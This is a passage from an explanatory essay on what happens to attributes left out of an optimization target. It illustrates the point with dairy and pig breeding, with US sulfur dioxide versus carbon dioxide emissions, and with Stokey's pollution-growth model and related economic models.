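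The alarming result in the first row comes from 20 cows. The larger experiments found either a delay of 11 days or no detectable delay, so fertility probably fell, but by much less than that result suggests. In ordinary herds, genetic correlations between yield and time to conception ranged from 0.15 to 0.68. Farmers give their best milkers more chances to conceive before culling them, which makes high-yielding cows look less fertile in these figures than they are.

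Some attributes improved without anyone selecting for them. Higher-yielding cows tended to have slightly fewer ovarian cysts and displaced stomachs, although the correlations were no stronger than −0.15. In pigs, selection for growth should also produce heavier piglets, which are more likely to survive (the correlations were 0.41 and 0.50). These traits resemble the complementary attributes in the model, so a breeding goal that leaves out 20 traits will not necessarily harm all 20.

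Breeders eventually changed what they selected for. In 1998, Rauw and colleagues recommended selecting for health and reproduction. They thought livestock breeders would have to accept slower gains in production, and expected genetic trends to take five to ten years to respond. According to the Dutch agricultural site Groen Kennisnet, the problems with dairy fertility became apparent around 2000, and breeders then shifted much of their attention from milk to health and reproduction. From about 2010, genomic selection, which predicts an animal's merit from its DNA, made it easier to improve several traits together.

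These dates establish that breeders named fertility as the omitted attribute, but not that it recovered. Adding fertility to the index with too little weight could slow its decline without reversing it. The record also suggests that people are more likely to name an attribute when its loss shows up in their accounts. A cow that doesn't conceive costs the farmer money, but a chicken's pain doesn't appear in the accounts if the bird still reaches its slaughter weight.

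### Sulfur dioxide and carbon dioxide

Air pollution offers a clearer comparison, because the United States regulated two gases differently. Sulfur dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal and smelting ore, damages lungs and causes acid rain. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to national limits on it, and in 1990 Congress capped total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants. Carbon dioxide, which comes from burning any fossil fuel, had no national limit until rules for new cars took effect about four decades after the Clean Air Act.

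Inflation-adjusted American output almost quadrupled between 1970 and 2019. Official estimates show that emissions of sulfur dioxide, which the law named, fell by more than 90 percent over the same period. Energy-related emissions of carbon dioxide, which the law left out, rose by about 40 percent up to the mid-2000s, and in 2019 they were still about a fifth above their 1970 level. The model predicts this pattern for a named and an omitted attribute in a growing economy.

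There are rival explanations for the fall in sulfur dioxide:

- **Cleaner fuels.** Deregulation of the railroads around 1980 made it cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal east from Wyoming, and cheap natural gas later displaced a lot of coal. Power companies would have made some of these changes without any limits.
- **Moved factories.** Some dirty industries shrank or went abroad. But that would have reduced carbon dioxide as well, and much of the sulfur came from power plants, which can't move far from their customers.
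- **Cheaper removal.** A scrubber takes most of the sulfur out of a power plant's smoke. Capturing the carbon dioxide costs far more, so governments may have limited sulfur first because it was the easier gas to limit.

Cheaper removal is the hardest explanation to rule out, because it means the two gases differ in more than whether the law named them. Cleaner fuels also matter. By 2010, power plants emitted about 5 million tons of sulfur dioxide under a cap of about 9 million. An optimizer limited only by the cap would have emitted right up to it, so something else must have pushed emissions down, either cheaper natural gas or the stricter rules that companies expected.

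The timing is some evidence that the limits reduced emissions. Sulfur dioxide emissions rose by a little over half between 1940 and 1970, fell by about a quarter in the next 20 years, and fell most steeply after the cap. But output more than tripled between 1940 and 1970, so emissions per unit of output were already falling well before the national limits.

### Stokey's model

The economist Nancy Stokey published a growth model in 1998 that helps to explain the contrast. An economy could produce F if it used its dirtiest technique. It can also choose a cleaner technique, z, between 0 and 1, which gives up some output to reduce pollution:

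- Output available to use is Y = Fz.
- Pollution is X = Fz^β, with β greater than 1.

If β is 2, for example, halving z halves output and cuts pollution to a quarter.

Producers who pay nothing for pollution want the highest output, so they choose the dirtiest technique, z = 1, at every level of F. Growth makes this corner solution worse, because pollution at z = 1 equals F and rises with it.

A planner who values clean air weighs extra output against extra pollution. Suppose β is 2 and true utility is 1 − 1/Y − X/200, so that extra output is worth less and less but each unit of pollution does the same harm. A small increase in z raises utility by 1/(Fz²) per unit of z through output and lowers it by Fz/100 per unit through pollution. At F = 10, the two effects are equal at z = 1. In a poorer economy (F < 10), the planner would prefer a technique dirtier than any available, so chooses the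 dirtiest, as the producers do. In a richer economy (F > 10), the planner chooses z = (10/F)^(2/3).

| Potential output F | Pollution, producers | Utility, producers | Output, planner | Pollution, planner | Utility, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.85 | 10 | 10 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.59 | 20 | 5 | 0.93 |
| 270 | 270 | −0.35 | 30 | 3.3 | 0.95 |

Up to the threshold, pollution is the same with or without a planner. Above it, the planner gives up a growing share of potential output, and pollution falls. With no charge, people are best off when F is about 14, and further growth harms them. Andreoni and Levinson (2001) describe the planner's path as an upside-down V that peaks at the threshold.

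A planner brings pollution down, as in the table, only if extra output loses its value quickly. If utility from output were the logarithm of Y, pollution would level off at the threshold. If output lost its value more slowly than that, pollution would keep rising, though by less than under the producers. Stern (2004) notes that most models of this kind can produce a rise and then a fall in pollution, but that the result depends on their assumptions and on the values of particular parameters. Including an attribute in the objective stops an optimizer from ignoring it, but how far the attribute recovers depends on how much people want it.

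In the model, a fixed charge also becomes too low as the economy grows. If producers pay t units of output per unit of pollution, they choose z = 1/(2t), or the dirtiest technique if t is 0.5 or less. This choice doesn't depend on F, so pollution still grows in proportion to the economy. To match the planner, the charge has to rise from 0.5 at the threshold to 2 when F is 80 and 4.5 when F is 270. A cap on total pollution doesn't have this problem, because producers have to adopt cleaner techniques as they grow. Rules that limit emissions per unit of fuel, like those of the 1970s for new power plants, are closer to the fixed charge.

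American sulfur dioxide emissions roughly follow the planner's path, rising to a peak around 1970 and then falling for decades. Carbon dioxide emissions fit the producers' path much less closely. *The Green Solow Model* points out that in threshold models such as Stokey's, emissions rise in proportion to output when policy is inactive. But American carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 40 percent while output tripled, so emissions per unit of output fell by more than half with no national limit. Carbon efficiency improved without being an explicit goal because firms make more profit when they burn less fuel for the same output.

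In *The Green Solow model*, Brock and Taylor offer an explanation that needs no planner and no threshold. The economy spends a constant share of its output on limiting pollution, and the technology for doing so improves at a steady rate, a. In the long run, emissions grow at the growth rate of output minus a. A young economy builds up capital quickly, so output grows faster than the technology improves, and emissions rise. Growth later slows, and if a is high enough, emissions fall, completing an upside-down U without any change in priorities.

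This is a serious alternative to the view that the law cleaned up the air. But the two gases shared one economy and one growth rate, so in this model the difference between them must come entirely from a. Between 1970 and 2019, emissions per unit of output fell by a little over 2 percent a year for carbon dioxide and by more than 8 percent a year for sulfur dioxide. Probably sulfur was easier to cut and the limits also gave companies a reason to cut it, since few power companies would buy a scrubber they weren't required to use.

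Copeland and Taylor, in *The trade induced degradation hypothesis*, write that markets do not automatically adopt cleaner techniques as incomes rise. Richer people may want cleaner air, but a government has to be willing and able to turn that wish into regulation. They study myopic governments, which respond fully to pollution's current harm but only partly to its future harm. Such a government would limit sulfur dioxide, which makes its own voters cough, long before carbon dioxide, whose effects build up over decades and fall mostly on other countries.
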